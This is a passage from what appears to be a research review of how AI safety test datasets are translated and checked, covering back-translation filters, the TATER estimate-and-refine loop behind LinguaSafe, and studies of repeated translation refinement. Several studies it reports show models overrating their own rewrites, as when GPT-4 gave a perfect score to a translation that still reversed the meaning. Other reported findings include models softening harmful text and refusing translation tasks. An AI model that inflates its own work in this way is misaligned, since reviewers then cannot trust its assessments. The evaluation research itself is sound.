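The label-consistency filter that Joshi and colleagues used in 2025 also translates each sample back into English, but it compares only the guard model's labels for the two English texts. If translation has changed the cinema in Leeds to one in Lyon, the sample should still pass, because both versions are harmful. They put labels first because they hypothesised that a sample with a slightly different meaning still helps to train a guard model.

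Their guard model, Llama-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, works better in English. On their test prompts, its F1 score was 86 in English, 59 in Hindi and 50 in Japanese. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Labelling the Hindi text directly would have caused many mismatches unrelated to the translation.

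A second filter checked for changes in meaning by having a judge model rate each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting. Samples needed a score of at least 3.5 out of 5. The researchers chose this low threshold to discard as few samples as possible, so translations with noticeable faults could pass.

The description of the two filters doesn't say how many samples they removed, so we can't use it to estimate how often translation changed a label. The filters may not have changed the test data. The two test sets cover nine languages and contain 17,676 and 8,883 samples, which divide evenly into 1,964 and 987 per language. That would be a coincidence if the filters had removed a different number of samples from each language.

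Adding the quality filters slightly improved the guard models trained on the data, raising their average F1 score on eight tests from 83.1 to 84.2. Scores rose on five tests and fell on three, with the largest gain on XSafety, from 62.8 to 67.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label check, because the researchers added both filters together and describe some filtering in the earlier versions too. It also doesn't show whether the filter discarded the right samples, because it measures only the trained model's performance.

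Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation errors can cause good samples to be discarded, and this risk could be large. In Nawal and colleagues' audit, 6.4% of harmful requests lost their harmful intent when translated into Igbo. If back-translation has the same error rate and the guard model makes no mistakes, then of 1,000 harmful prompts, 64 would lose their harmful intent in translation, and 60 of the remaining 936 would lose it in back-translation. The filter would discard all 124, although nearly half of them would be good translations.

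The filter can also keep bad samples, because two wrong labels can match. In Kim and colleagues' results, OpenAI's moderation tool gave the same answer before and after the round trip for 97.8% of harmful prompts, but it had flagged only 30% of the originals. For the other 70%, the answer would still have matched if the round trip had made the prompt completely harmless. If every mismatch was a lost flag, about 7% of the flagged prompts lost theirs, compared with 2.2% of all harmful prompts.

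### Are the checks weakest where errors are most common?

Automatic checks are probably less reliable for low-resource languages, but few studies have tested this directly. The Amharic pilot is the clearest evidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* also switched off the intent check for Yoruba, where one translator had often produced repetitive text. In Nawal and colleagues' audit, judges disagreed far more about the Igbo translations than about the Chinese ones.

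Back-translation has a similar weakness because it depends on how well a system translates from the low-resource language. Hawkins and colleagues' reviewers found a 26% error rate in NLLB's English translations of Irish and Tagalog answers. If back-translation had the same error rate, comparing its meaning with the original's would reject about a quarter of perfect translations.

Recent tests of quality estimation provide little evidence about low-resource languages. Guttmann and colleagues use Ukrainian as their "low-resource" language, but it has far more text online than Amharic or Igbo. None of the four models in their study listed a larger share of invented or duplicate errors for Ukrainian than for German. Joshi and colleagues applied their filters to Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Zhou and colleagues used only Chinese and Spanish, and note that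 extending their design to lower-resource languages would require measuring translation quality and intent preservation for those languages.

An automatic check can be just as useful when many translations are faulty, because a larger share of its rejections are right. Suppose a check catches 80% of faulty translations and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 10 of 1,000 translations are faulty, it rejects 8 faulty translations and 99 good ones, so about 7% of its rejections are right. If 200 are faulty, it rejects 160 faulty translations and 80 good ones, so about 67% are right.

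That advantage disappears when the judge can't read the language. If 260 of 1,000 translations were faulty, as Gemini's verdicts on Igbo would imply, and a judge rejected all of them along with 29 of every 30 good ones, as in the Amharic pilot, it would reject about 975 translations. Of those, 27% would be faulty, compared with 26% of the whole dataset, so a random selection would be almost as informative.

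## How does an estimate-and-refine loop work, and how far did it cut errors in Bengali and Malay?

In an estimate-and-refine loop, a model translates a text, lists the faults in the translation, and rewrites it to try to remove them. A dataset builder can therefore try to repair bad translations, whereas a check that only accepts or rejects them leaves the builder to discard them or start again. Ning and colleagues used such a loop to build part of LinguaSafe and reported that the share of texts with errors fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. However, they don't define an error or say whether people had already corrected the texts behind the lower figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loop and how many wrong safety labels it prevented.

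### The steps of the procedure

Ning and colleagues adapted their procedure, TATER (Task-Aware Translate, Estimate and Refine), from *TEaR* (2024), a general method for translating with language models, by adding the requirements of a safety test. They used TATER only for the transcreated part of LinguaSafe, the part that started from English safety datasets. LinguaSafe also contains direct translations, and native texts from sources such as online forums and social media. Ning and colleagues don't give the size of each part.

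A text goes through four steps:

1. **Translate.** Google Translate or a language model produces a first version.
2. **Estimate.** A language model compares this version with the English, lists its errors and scores it.
3. **Refine.** If the score is below a threshold, a language model rewrites the text.
4. **Human review.** Annotators check every text, including those that needed no rewrite, and correct it where necessary.

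The estimate has two parts. The first is a list of MQM errors, sorted into types such as accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions, and graded critical, major or minor. The second is a task score from 0 to 1 for how well the text would work as a safety test in the target language, with a note on the main problem. A score of 1 means the text is perfect, 0.9 that its faults are negligible, 0.7 that minor faults slightly affect the test, 0.5 that major faults affect it, and 0 that the text is useless as a test.

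For the rewrite, the model receives the English text, the first translation and the estimate. It is instructed to find and correct the faulty phrase, reread the result as a native speaker would, and make sure the whole text meets the test's requirements.

This approach keeps the good parts of a translation, but it can also keep a fault that wasn't caught in the estimate step. If the first version dropped "without her knowing" and the omission isn't on the error list, the model may improve the remaining words and leave the gap. Al Sahili and colleagues avoided this risk by retranslating failed texts from the English, without giving the model the failed version. Most of their failures were incomplete or badly formatted outputs, so starting again made sense. Neither study compared the two approaches.

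The model may also refuse to handle a harmful text. Ning and colleagues told it to refuse with a fixed English sentence, "Sorry, I cannot transcreate this prompt," which software can find easily, unlike the Swahili refusal that the HaloGuard developers' first search missed. Ning and colleagues don't report how many prompts they lost to refusals.

### One prompt through all four steps

Suppose the English prompt is "How can I pull the wool over my landlord's eyes and get out of paying the $50 cleaning fee?" and the target language is Malay. The table follows this invented example, with the Malay versions shown in English. It assumes a threshold of 0.8 because Ning and colleagues don't state theirs.

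| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Translate | "How can I persuade my landlord to cancel the $50 cleaning fee?" |
| Estimate, error list | Minor error: "persuade" leaves out the deception. Minor error: the fee is still in dollars. |
| Estimate, task score | 0.2, because the text no longer asks how to deceive anyone |
| Refine | "How can I trick my landlord into cancelling the 200-ringgit cleaning fee?" |
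| Human review | The reviewer replaces a stiff word for "landlord" with the everyday one and confirms that the request is still for a deception. |

The first version is fluent and on the right subject, so someone who reads only the Malay would have no reason to object to it. The error list doesn't make the problem look serious either, because TATER grades MQM errors by how much they disrupt reading, and "persuade" reads smoothly. Only the task score shows that the prompt has become harmless.

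### Asking whether the text still tests the same risk

The procedure is "task-aware" because its estimate includes a task score alongside the MQM grades, which don't measure harm. When the two conflict, the model's instructions give priority to the task. For example, a strict translator would keep the $50 in the landlord prompt, but a Malay user would more naturally write an amount in ringgit, so the less literal version is right here.

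Ning and colleagues gave the model five rules. It should adapt currencies, dates, names and addresses to local conventions, preserve the harmful intent even where the wording changes, replace idioms with natural equivalents, ensure the text tests the same risk, and respect the specific type of harm. The last rule limits the first, so the model may not change the gender in a prompt about gender bias, and it must keep the nationality or ethnic group in a prompt about regional bias. A rule like this might have prevented the error in Oppong and colleagues' adapted prompt about American Indians.

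Giving priority to the task can let changes in meaning through. A translation about how to trick the landlord into returning a deposit tests much the same risk as the original, so it could get a high task score and keep a correct label. But it is a different question, so a researcher comparing the English and Malay answers would be comparing answers to two different prompts. The threshold also seems to apply only to the task score. If so, a text with clumsy grammar but a high task score would go to the human reviewers without a rewrite.

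The procedure depends on a model that can judge Bengali and Malay translations. In the HaloGuard pilot, a judge model rejected nearly every accurate Amharic translation, so a loop using that judge would have rewritten almost everything needlessly. Models can probably judge Bengali better than Amharic. Al Sahili and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, label prompts as harmful or benign, and its labels matched the original ones for 85.9% of Bengali prompts and 88.7% of English prompts. Spotting a harmful prompt is easier than finding a subtle fault in its translation, but the result suggests that a model can follow Bengali well enough to be useful.

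### Harm may rise but never fall

TATER's task rules count a translation as an error in itself if it is less harmful than the original, but not if it is more harmful. The instructions require the same level of risk as in the original, but they also say that severity may increase and must not decrease. The human reviewers followed the same rule.

This rule can be defended because language models tend to tone down harmful text, so an instruction that favors harsher wording may bring the translation closer to the original. Also, if the only labels are "harmful" and "benign", a harsher version of a harmful prompt is still correctly labeled "harmful".

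LinguaSafe, however, has four severity levels, and the rule could reduce the number of errors while introducing a bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 translations are one level too mild and another 100 are one level too harsh, so the average severity is correct. If the loop repairs all the translations that are too mild and none that are too harsh, the number of errors halves, but the average severity becomes 0.1 levels too high.

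The effect on LinguaSafe's scores depends on the level. In one of its tests, a model reads five prompts and selects the unsafe ones. The scoring counts each prompt as partly unsafe and partly safe, according to its severity label and a factor α between 0 and 1:

| Severity label | Weight as unsafe | With α = 0.6 | Weight as safe, with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 1 − α/3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
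| L1 | 1 − 2α/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| L0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ning and colleagues set α to 0.6, so a label that is wrong by one level changes a prompt's weight by 0.2 between L3 and L2 or between L2 and L1, but by 0.6 between L1 and L0. An error that turns a benign prompt into a slightly harmful one, or the reverse, changes the weight three times as much as a one-level error higher up the scale.

The prompt "How do I steal the show at my sister's wedding?" is benign and should be labelled L0. If the Malay version asks how to steal things at the wedding, it should be labelled at least L1. A model that selects the Malay version as unsafe is right, but under the old label this counts as a full false alarm. Under L1, it would count as 0.6 of a correct detection and 0.4 of a false alarm. LinguaSafe also measures how often models refuse L0 prompts, so a justified refusal of this one would count as oversensitivity.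 Ning and colleagues' instructions are ambiguous about such a change. They require the model to correct mistranslations and replace idioms with natural equivalents, which should restore the original meaning. But they also allow severity to rise and make no exception for benign prompts, so the faulty version might still get a high task score and not be rewritten.

Al Sahili and colleagues instead used a two-sided rule, telling their translator not to make a prompt "safer or more harmful". Their collection includes the safe prompts from XSTest, so making prompts more harmful would have damaged the test as much as making them safer. The two-sided rule is also better for a dataset with severity levels.

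In LinguaSafe, language models and human reviewers labelled the severity of each entry, which could limit the damage from translation errors. Ning and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On 500 random entries, labels from people alone agreed with those from people and models together at 0.89. The annotation form records a language for each entry, which suggests that annotators labelled the finished text in each language and not just the English. In that case, a prompt that became harsher in translation could still get the right label. But it would no longer match its English source, so a difference in scores between the two languages could come from the difference in how harmful the prompts are.

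### From 71% to 12%, and from 36% to 3%

To measure the loop's effect, Ning and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 texts "from both Bengali and Malay transcreations". This could mean 500 texts in each language or 500 in total, perhaps 250 in each. The table gives 95% intervals for both cases, calculated with Wilson's formula, which works well for percentages near zero.

| Language | Version | Error rate | Interval for 500 texts | Interval for 250 texts |
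|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Plain translation by a language model | 71% | 66.9% to 74.8% | 65.1% to 76.3% |
| Bengali | After TATER | 12% | 9.4% to 15.1% | 8.5% to 16.6% |
| Malay | Plain translation by a language model | 36% | 31.9% to 40.3% | 30.3% to 42.1% |
| Malay | After TATER | 3% | 1.8% to 4.9% | 1.5% to 5.9% |

The intervals for the error rates before and after refinement are far apart in both languages, whichever sample size is right. They account only for sampling variation. A different definition of an error could change the rates much more, as it did for Igbo in Nawal and colleagues' audit.

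The loop cut the error rate by 83% in Bengali and by 92% in Malay. The gap between the languages shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grew, with Bengali having about twice as many errors as Malay before the loop and four times as many after it. The gap in points matters more to a researcher comparing safety scores, because it limits how much translation errors can widen the difference between the two scores. The ratio is more useful for planning further corrections, because reviewers would have to find and fix about 120 faulty texts in every 1,000 in Bengali and about 30 in Malay.

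The growth in the ratio is less certain than the fall in the error rates. With 500 texts per language, the growth is probably real, but with 250 it could be chance. The rates are also rounded to whole percentages, so the final ratio could be anywhere from 3.3 to 5 even within the sample. If the growth is real, one explanation is that a model with a better command of Malay translates it better and also finds and fixes more of its own mistakes, which would mean that the loop helps least in the languages the model translates worst.

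### What counted as an error?

Ning and colleagues do not define an error for these figures. They may have counted any MQM error, only errors that affect the safety test, or something in between. If one awkward phrase was enough to count a text as faulty, most of the faulty texts may still have had the right safety label.

The reviewers may also have held the plain translations to a standard that the translator was not told to meet. Under the rules for transcreation, an accurate translation that leaves $50 in dollars has an error. If the two samples used the same English prompts, missing local details should have affected both languages about equally. They could then account for at most about half of the Bengali errors, because only 36% of the Malay texts had any errors.

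Other results for Bengali suggest that the rate of label errors is far below 71%. Al Sahili and colleagues had a judge model label the English and Bengali versions of each prompt separately. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 8.5% benign in Bengali. Some of these changes must come from inconsistency in the judge. Its accuracy was only 2.8 points lower in Bengali than in English, and the researchers treat such drops as a rough measure of how much translation changes labels. They used a different translator, GPT-5-mini, and different prompts, so their results don't contradict the 71%, but they make it unlikely that most of those errors changed a label.

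In another rough comparison, about 22% of the requests that failed the strict test in Nawal and colleagues' audit had lost their harmful intent. If the same share applied to the flawed translations among Ning and colleagues' Bengali texts, about 15% of all the texts would have lost their harm before the loop and about 3% after it. The 3% figure could easily be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the loop gives priority to harm, and so may remove label errors first and leave mostly awkward wording. But it may be too low because the surviving errors are the ones the model overlooked, and a fluent, softened request is easy to overlook.

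A plain error rate also gives every faulty text the same weight. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages including Bengali. They used a statistical model to estimate how much harder each translated prompt was to respond to safely than its English version and the language's overall difficulty would predict. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, but severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, caused some of the most extreme cases. A loop that removed many small errors but missed a few severe ones would therefore greatly reduce the error rate while having little effect on the results that most need correcting.

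### Before or after human correction?

The lower error rates could describe the translations before or after human reviewers revised them. Ning and colleagues write that the rates fell to 12% and 3% "under human inspection" after the complete process. Their main description presents that process as three software steps followed by human review, which would mean that people only counted the errors. But their appendix describes human review as a crucial part of the framework. Mustafa and Wu also include human refinement in their account of TATER and attribute the fall in errors to the combination of software and human work.

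The first reading fits the wording better, since Ning and colleagues present the figures as proof that the loop improves a language model's output. It also implies that the loop performed very well. A faulty translation ends up correct only if the estimate catches it and the rewrite repairs it, so:

residual error rate = initial error rate × (1 − share caught × share repaired)

For Bengali, this gives 12% = 71% × (1 − 0.83). The share of faulty texts that the estimate caught, multiplied by the share of those that the rewrite repaired, must be 0.83, so neither share can be below 83%. If the two were equal, each would be 91% for Bengali and about 96% for Malay. The formula assumes that the loop never damaged a good translation. If it did, it must have caught and repaired more of the bad ones.

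If people had corrected the texts before the final error rate was measured, the loop could have done much less. Suppose it reduced the Bengali error rate from 71% to 30%, and reviewers then fixed 60% of the remaining faulty texts. The final rate would still be the published 12%, but the share of faulty texts the loop caught times the share of those it repaired would be only 0.58. A team that used the loop without reviewers would then have errors in 30% of its texts, two and a half times the published rate.

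How the samples were inspected could also have affected the count. Ning and colleagues don't say who inspected them or whether the inspectors knew which texts had been through the loop. An inspector who knows that a text has been corrected may check it less critically.

### Which part of the loop did the work?

Ning and colleagues compare only the starting point with the end result. They don't test the task score, the error list or the rewrite separately, so any of these could account for most of the improvement. They also don't name the models that translated, estimated and rewrote the texts. If a single model did all three, it may have repeated the same errors at each step, and a team using a different model could get very different results.

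The comparison may also favour the loop. The starting point was a "vanilla" translation, which suggests that the translator received no special instructions, while the loop had five detailed rules about harm and local conventions. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the rules, and a single translation prompt containing them might achieve that part without any estimate or rewrite. Testing this would have required a third sample, translated once under the full rules.

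To choose a translator, Al Sahili and colleagues tried five models with three sets of instructions each on the same 70 Thai texts, and counted the outputs that were complete and correctly formatted. GPT-5-mini produced 67, 68 and 66 valid outputs under the three sets. Under the set they chose, the five models ranged from 59 to 70. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, at least for formatting. Testing TATER's parts separately in a similar way, with human ratings of meaning and harm, would help to explain its results.

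TATER, as Ning and colleagues describe it, also includes only one rewrite. They mention no second estimate to check whether the rewrite removed the faults or added new ones, so the human reviewers had to check for both.

### What the remaining errors could do to LinguaSafe's scores

Ning and colleagues tested nine models on LinguaSafe and gave each model a vulnerability score for each language. The score combines results from the selection test with the rate of unsafe answers, and lower is better. Eight of the nine models scored worse in Bengali than in Malay, and the average scores were 32.7 in Bengali and 27.9 in Malay.

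Leftover errors could explain part of this 4.8-point difference. After TATER, the error rate was 9 points higher in the Bengali texts than in the Malay texts, so errors could explain the whole difference if about half of the additional faulty texts counted against the models. But an unusually large share of the errors would have to affect the results, and in the same direction.

Translation errors are a poor explanation for the largest gaps between Bengali and Malay scores. Llama 3.1 8B did 14 points worse in Bengali (47.0) than in Malay (33.0), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in Bengali (24.0) than in Malay (26.6). Both models were tested on the same data, so most of the contrast must come from the models. Translation errors are harder to rule out for GPT-4o, which scored 24.5 in Bengali and 19.9 in Malay.

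The two languages' prompt sets also differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that LinguaSafe's native texts have no matching versions in other languages, so a Bengali score partly reflects which Bengali texts the researchers found. Scoring the transcreated prompts separately would remove this difference and make the effect of the remaining errors clearer.

Because the loop compares each text with an English original, it can restore a threat or a deception that the first translation lost, but even a perfect loop couldn't add a kind of harm that the English dataset never included. Mustafa and Wu call TATER the most sophisticated attempt to deal with translation distortion among the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, but they note that its source material is English and that LinguaSafe's harm categories are Western in origin.

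## Does refining a translation again and again keep improving it?

Repeated refinement usually improves a translation for only the first round or two. Further rounds tend to add little, and in some tests they make the translation worse. The gains are mostly in how naturally the translation reads, while accuracy improves less reliably.

This evidence comes mostly from ordinary text, such as news, parliamentary speeches and fiction. The failures probably carry over to harmful prompts, because a model that overlooks a missing phrase in a news story can also overlook one in a harmful request. The gains are less certain to carry over, because language models tend to tone down harmful text and none of the tests measured whether a harmful text stayed harmful. The fall in LinguaSafe's error rates doesn't show whether repeated rewriting helps, since its procedure included only one rewrite.

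### TEaR's three steps

*TEaR*, the general method that Ning and colleagues adapted for LinguaSafe, uses a single language model to translate a text, estimate the translation's quality and refine it. If the model finds no MQM errors, it leaves the translation unchanged.

TEaR's separate error check makes it selective. When GPT-4o mini translated 2,037 English texts into Chinese, TEaR rewrote only 693 of the translations, while two earlier methods without such a check rewrote 1,694 and 1,854. Those 693 translations were weaker than average before rewriting, scoring 78.6 on xCOMET, an automatic quality score out of 100, compared with 87.8 for the whole set.

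The main tests covered translation in both directions between English and four other languages: Chinese, German, Russian and Czech. One round of refinement raised the average xCOMET score by 0.42 points for translations into English and 0.18 for translations from English. The researchers also ran eight rounds for English to Chinese.

| English to Chinese | xCOMET (higher is better) | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
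|---|---|---|
| First translation | 87.75 | 3.70 |
| After one round | 87.99 | 3.18 |
| After eight rounds | 88.31 | 2.40 |

The MQM penalty fell by 35% over eight rounds of refinement, but two fifths of that fall came in the first round. GPT-4 Turbo, not human raters, assigned the penalties, using a method closely related to the one TEaR used to find errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing whatever this method marks as an error, whether or not a person would object.

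TEaR's gains depend heavily on the error list. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 rewrote translations using error lists from three sources. The table shows how much the rewrites changed the COMET score, another automatic measure, for texts with two types of listed error.

| Source of the error list | Listed mistranslations | Listed omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without examples | +0.15 | −0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 with three examples | +0.84 | −1.16 |
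| GPT-4 with human help | +3.34 | +4.34 |

Each source listed different errors, so the rows cover different texts. Even so, it is worrying that acting on GPT-3.5's reports of missing text made translations worse on average. If nothing was missing, the rewrite may have added words that didn't belong. Omissions can change a prompt's safety label, so the estimate needs to be accurate for them.

None of TEaR's refinement tests included a low-resource language.

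### One round with a small model

In *IRB-MT at WMT25 Translation Task*, Grubišić and Korenčić (2025) tested one round of refinement on a wider range of languages at the 2025 WMT contest, an annual comparison of translation systems. Gemma 3 12B translated each paragraph, reasoned about possible improvements in about 300 words, and wrote a final version.

The organisers combined several automatic measures into one score per language pair, where lower is better. On this score, the refined system beat the plain Gemma model in 29 of 31 pairs.

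| Language pair | Plain Gemma | With one refinement |
|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| English to Bengali | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| English to Maasai | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Czech to German | 11.2 | 12.1 |

Refinement may not explain all of the gains. Grubišić and Korenčić compared their system with their own run of the plain model, using a different automatic measure, and their system's scores were similar or only slightly better in most pairs. The organisers' run may have differed from their system in ways other than refinement, such as how it divided the texts.

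The loss in Maasai is a reason for caution about refinement in low-resource languages, though it is only one result. Seven of the nine other small models the organisers included for comparison also beat the refined system there. A model that is poor at Maasai has little basis for correcting its own Maasai translations. Overall, the system ranked in the middle, so one round of refinement didn't make a small model competitive with the best systems.

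### What happens after the first round

Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) found in *Feedback as an Interface* that even one round of refinement can make translations worse on average. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated English and German parliamentary sentences, and each translation received feedback from all seven. After one rewrite, the average xCOMET score fell from 83.46 to 82.13. When the models used their own feedback, it fell to 81.40.

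A second round of refinement lowered the score further, from 81.95 after the first round to 78.79 after the second on a smaller set of texts. The losses ranged from 5.5 points for Mistral 7B to 0.8 for Gemma 3 27B.

Poorer feedback may explain why these results are worse than TEaR's. Liu and colleagues asked the evaluating model only for a score from 0 to 100 and used any explanation it added as feedback. TEaR asked for a list of specific errors and left a translation unchanged if the list was empty. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked the models for a second version without feedback, and the score rose by 0.39 points, which suggests that poor feedback was worse than none.

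Shorter feedback also led to a higher average score: 83.30 when it gave only a score, the main problem and a recommendation, compared with 80.67 when it kept all the supporting detail. A long list of minor complaints may prompt a model to change parts of the text that were already right.

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, ran four rounds of refinement on fiction in seven language pairs. They gave the models a simple instruction to improve the translation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the results out of 100. The table shows five of the nine models, with each gain measured from the first translation.

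| Model | First translation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | +4.6 | +6.6 | +7.6 | +7.0 |

All nine models improved, but after the second round no model's score changed by more than 1.1 points. A third or fourth round of this kind is hard to justify for a team with a limited budget.

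### Smoother wording without better accuracy

Refinement can raise a translation's overall score while making it less accurate, and accuracy matters more for safety labels. Tan and colleagues also had professional translators assess more than a million words of output from four of the models. The refined translations scored 4.4 to 12.2 points higher overall for all four, but accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points for three of them, while fluency and style improved.

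Accuracy still fell by 0.4 to 1.5 points for the same three models when they were asked to list MQM errors before rewriting, as in an estimate-and-refine loop. Only GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were the least accurate, improved.

A smaller comparison was more favourable to refinement. Translators who saw DeepSeek-V3's first and refined versions side by side preferred the refined one for accuracy in 50% of passages and the first one in 15.7%, with the rest tied. Most of that advantage came from Spanish, where the refined version won 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German.

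If refinement mainly fixes awkward wording, it may correct few wrong safety labels. A smoother translation may also be harder to check, because it has fewer odd phrases that would lead a reviewer to compare it with the source.

Tan and colleagues argue that a model refining a translation moves the whole text towards the wording it would be most likely to generate itself, whereas a human editor finds the faulty phrase and changes as little as possible. When Qwen2.5-14B refined DeepSeek-V3's much better translations, for example, their score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round. The models were also no more likely to change words that the translator had produced with low confidence than words it had produced with high confidence.

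If this account is right, repeated refinement may also soften harmful text. A model trained to avoid harmful language may choose milder wording for a threat or an insult, and each rewrite could weaken it further. This is an inference from how models treat ordinary text, and it needs testing on harmful prompts.

### When a model grades its own rewrites

A refinement loop can also seem to improve a translation when only the model's own rating of it has improved. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian into English and refine the results for ten rounds. Each model kept a rewrite only if it gave the new version a better score than the old one.

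GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose over ten rounds of refinement, but a separate measure that compared the translations with human ones showed no improvement. A human rater who checked 50 of the Yoruba texts found no measurable improvement either. Before refinement, GPT-4 rated its translations 8.1 points better than the human rater did, on a scale with a maximum penalty of 25. After ten rounds, the gap was 14.6 points.

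One of the Yoruba sentences was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, describing "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two rewrites, the translation was "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which still reversed the meaning. The human rater gave both versions a penalty of 11. GPT-4 also gave the first version 11, but it gave the later one 0, a perfect score.

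The same could happen to a prompt whose translation has lost a "not". But these results come from older models translating into English, and safety datasets need to be translated from English.

Newer models also favour their own translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write test texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, then grade all three models' English translations of them. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. The bias was generally stronger in languages with less text, and Gemini showed none in Kurdish, the best-resourced of the four. The same bias could affect a refinement loop in which one model both translates and estimates quality, though the study didn't involve refinement.

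Using a different model for the estimate should help, but it doesn't guarantee a better translation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, feedback from the best other model gave an average score of 83.32, compared with 81.40 for self-feedback, but this was still slightly below the score of the original translations. The 83.32 is also biased upward, because the researchers picked the best evaluator after seeing the results.

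### Keeping only what wins a comparison

In *MQM-APE*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024) added a step that tests whether correcting each listed error improves the translation. A model first lists the errors, then makes a separate edit for each one and compares the edited version with the original. If the edit isn't an improvement, the error is removed from the list.

In one example, a Chinese sentence about Mike going to a bookstore is translated as "Jerry went to the bookstore." The model correctly lists "Jerry" as an error but also lists "bookstore". Changing "Jerry" to "Mike" improves the translation, so that error stays on the list, but changing "bookstore" to "library" makes it worse, so that error is removed. After the same test on two minor errors, the total penalty falls from 12 points to 6.

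The method is meant for grading translations, and the edited versions are a by-product, but the same comparison could protect a refinement loop from harmful edits. In an ordinary loop, a reported error that doesn't exist can lead directly to a harmful edit. With the comparison added, an edit would be kept only if it was judged better than the text it would replace. Because each edit is tested separately, a bad one couldn't be accepted just because it came with a good one.

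Across eight open models, the filtered error lists matched human annotations better than the unfiltered ones. For translations from English into Assamese, Maithili, Kannada and Punjabi, filtering also made the models' scores for individual translations agree with human scores more often, by 0.5 to 14.4 percentage points. This shows that filtering improved grading in lower-resource languages, but it doesn't show that the translations improved.

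Some bad edits still pass the comparison. Depending on the model, two automatic measures both rated between 9% and 30% of the approved edits as worse than the original. The same model had listed the errors, made the edits and judged them, so bias toward its own output may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the model's judgment with CometKiwi, which removes that possible source of bias.

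When a model is asked which translation in a safety dataset is better, it could choose a fluent one that softens a harmful request over a clumsy one that preserves it. Asking the model separately whether the edited version still makes the same request would address this, if the model can read the language.

### Why a good dataset can get worse

A round of refinement can fail in several ways. The estimator may miss an error, which then stays in the translation. In TEaR, a translation judged error-free is not refined again, so later rounds can't fix it. The other failures damage good translations. The estimator may flag an error that isn't there, the rewrite may change more than it needs to, or the model may soften the text.

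A simple calculation shows how these failures add up. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong before a round, *r* the share of wrong translations that the round repairs, and *d* the share of correct ones that it damages. Then:

error rate after the round = *e* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *d*

If each round of refinement repairs the same share *r* of the wrong translations and damages the same share *d* of the correct ones, the error rate moves towards *d* / (*r* + *d*), wherever it started. For example, if each round repairs half of the wrong translations and damages 3% of the correct ones, the error rate approaches 5.7%.

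| Rounds | Dataset that starts with 26% errors | Dataset that starts with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The loop greatly improves the first dataset but nearly triples the error rate in the second. This fits the pattern Liu and colleagues observed. Refinement raised the average score by 3.3 points for German to Chinese, where the first translations were poor, and lowered it by 5.0 points for English to Spanish, where they were much better.

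Later rounds will probably repair a smaller share of the remaining errors than the table suggests, because the easy errors are fixed first. Softening could be the extreme case, where none of it is repaired. If each round softened 3% of the prompts that were still harmful and the estimator never detected it, 22% of the originally harmful prompts would be softened after eight rounds.

Refinement could therefore reduce one kind of error much more than another. At the rates in the table's example, one round would cut the share of Igbo requests that failed the strict test in Nawal and colleagues' audit from 26.0% to 15.2%. It would cut the share that had lost their harmful intent only from 6.4% to 6.0%.

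### Refining or translating better the first time

Repeated refinement can damage good translations, so improving the first translation may be safer. To deal with English words left in their Hindi training data, Hawkins and colleagues rewrote the translator's instruction instead of adding a refinement step.

The new instruction described a user who knew no English. It required the model to prefer common Hindustani or Urdu words to formal ones, and to write even names and acronyms in Devanagari. For example, it gave the everyday Hindi word for "horizontal" and ruled out both a formal word and the English word written in Devanagari. For the other seven languages, the model got only a short request to translate the text and keep its format.

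An instruction like this can prevent a recurring fault in every text at once, whereas a loop has to find it again in each text. The size of the improvement is unknown because there is no accuracy figure for the old instruction. The data was also harmless, so the result doesn't show whether a similar instruction would stop a model from softening threats in translation. A strict ban on English words could also make a prompt less natural by removing borrowed words that Hindi speakers use every day.

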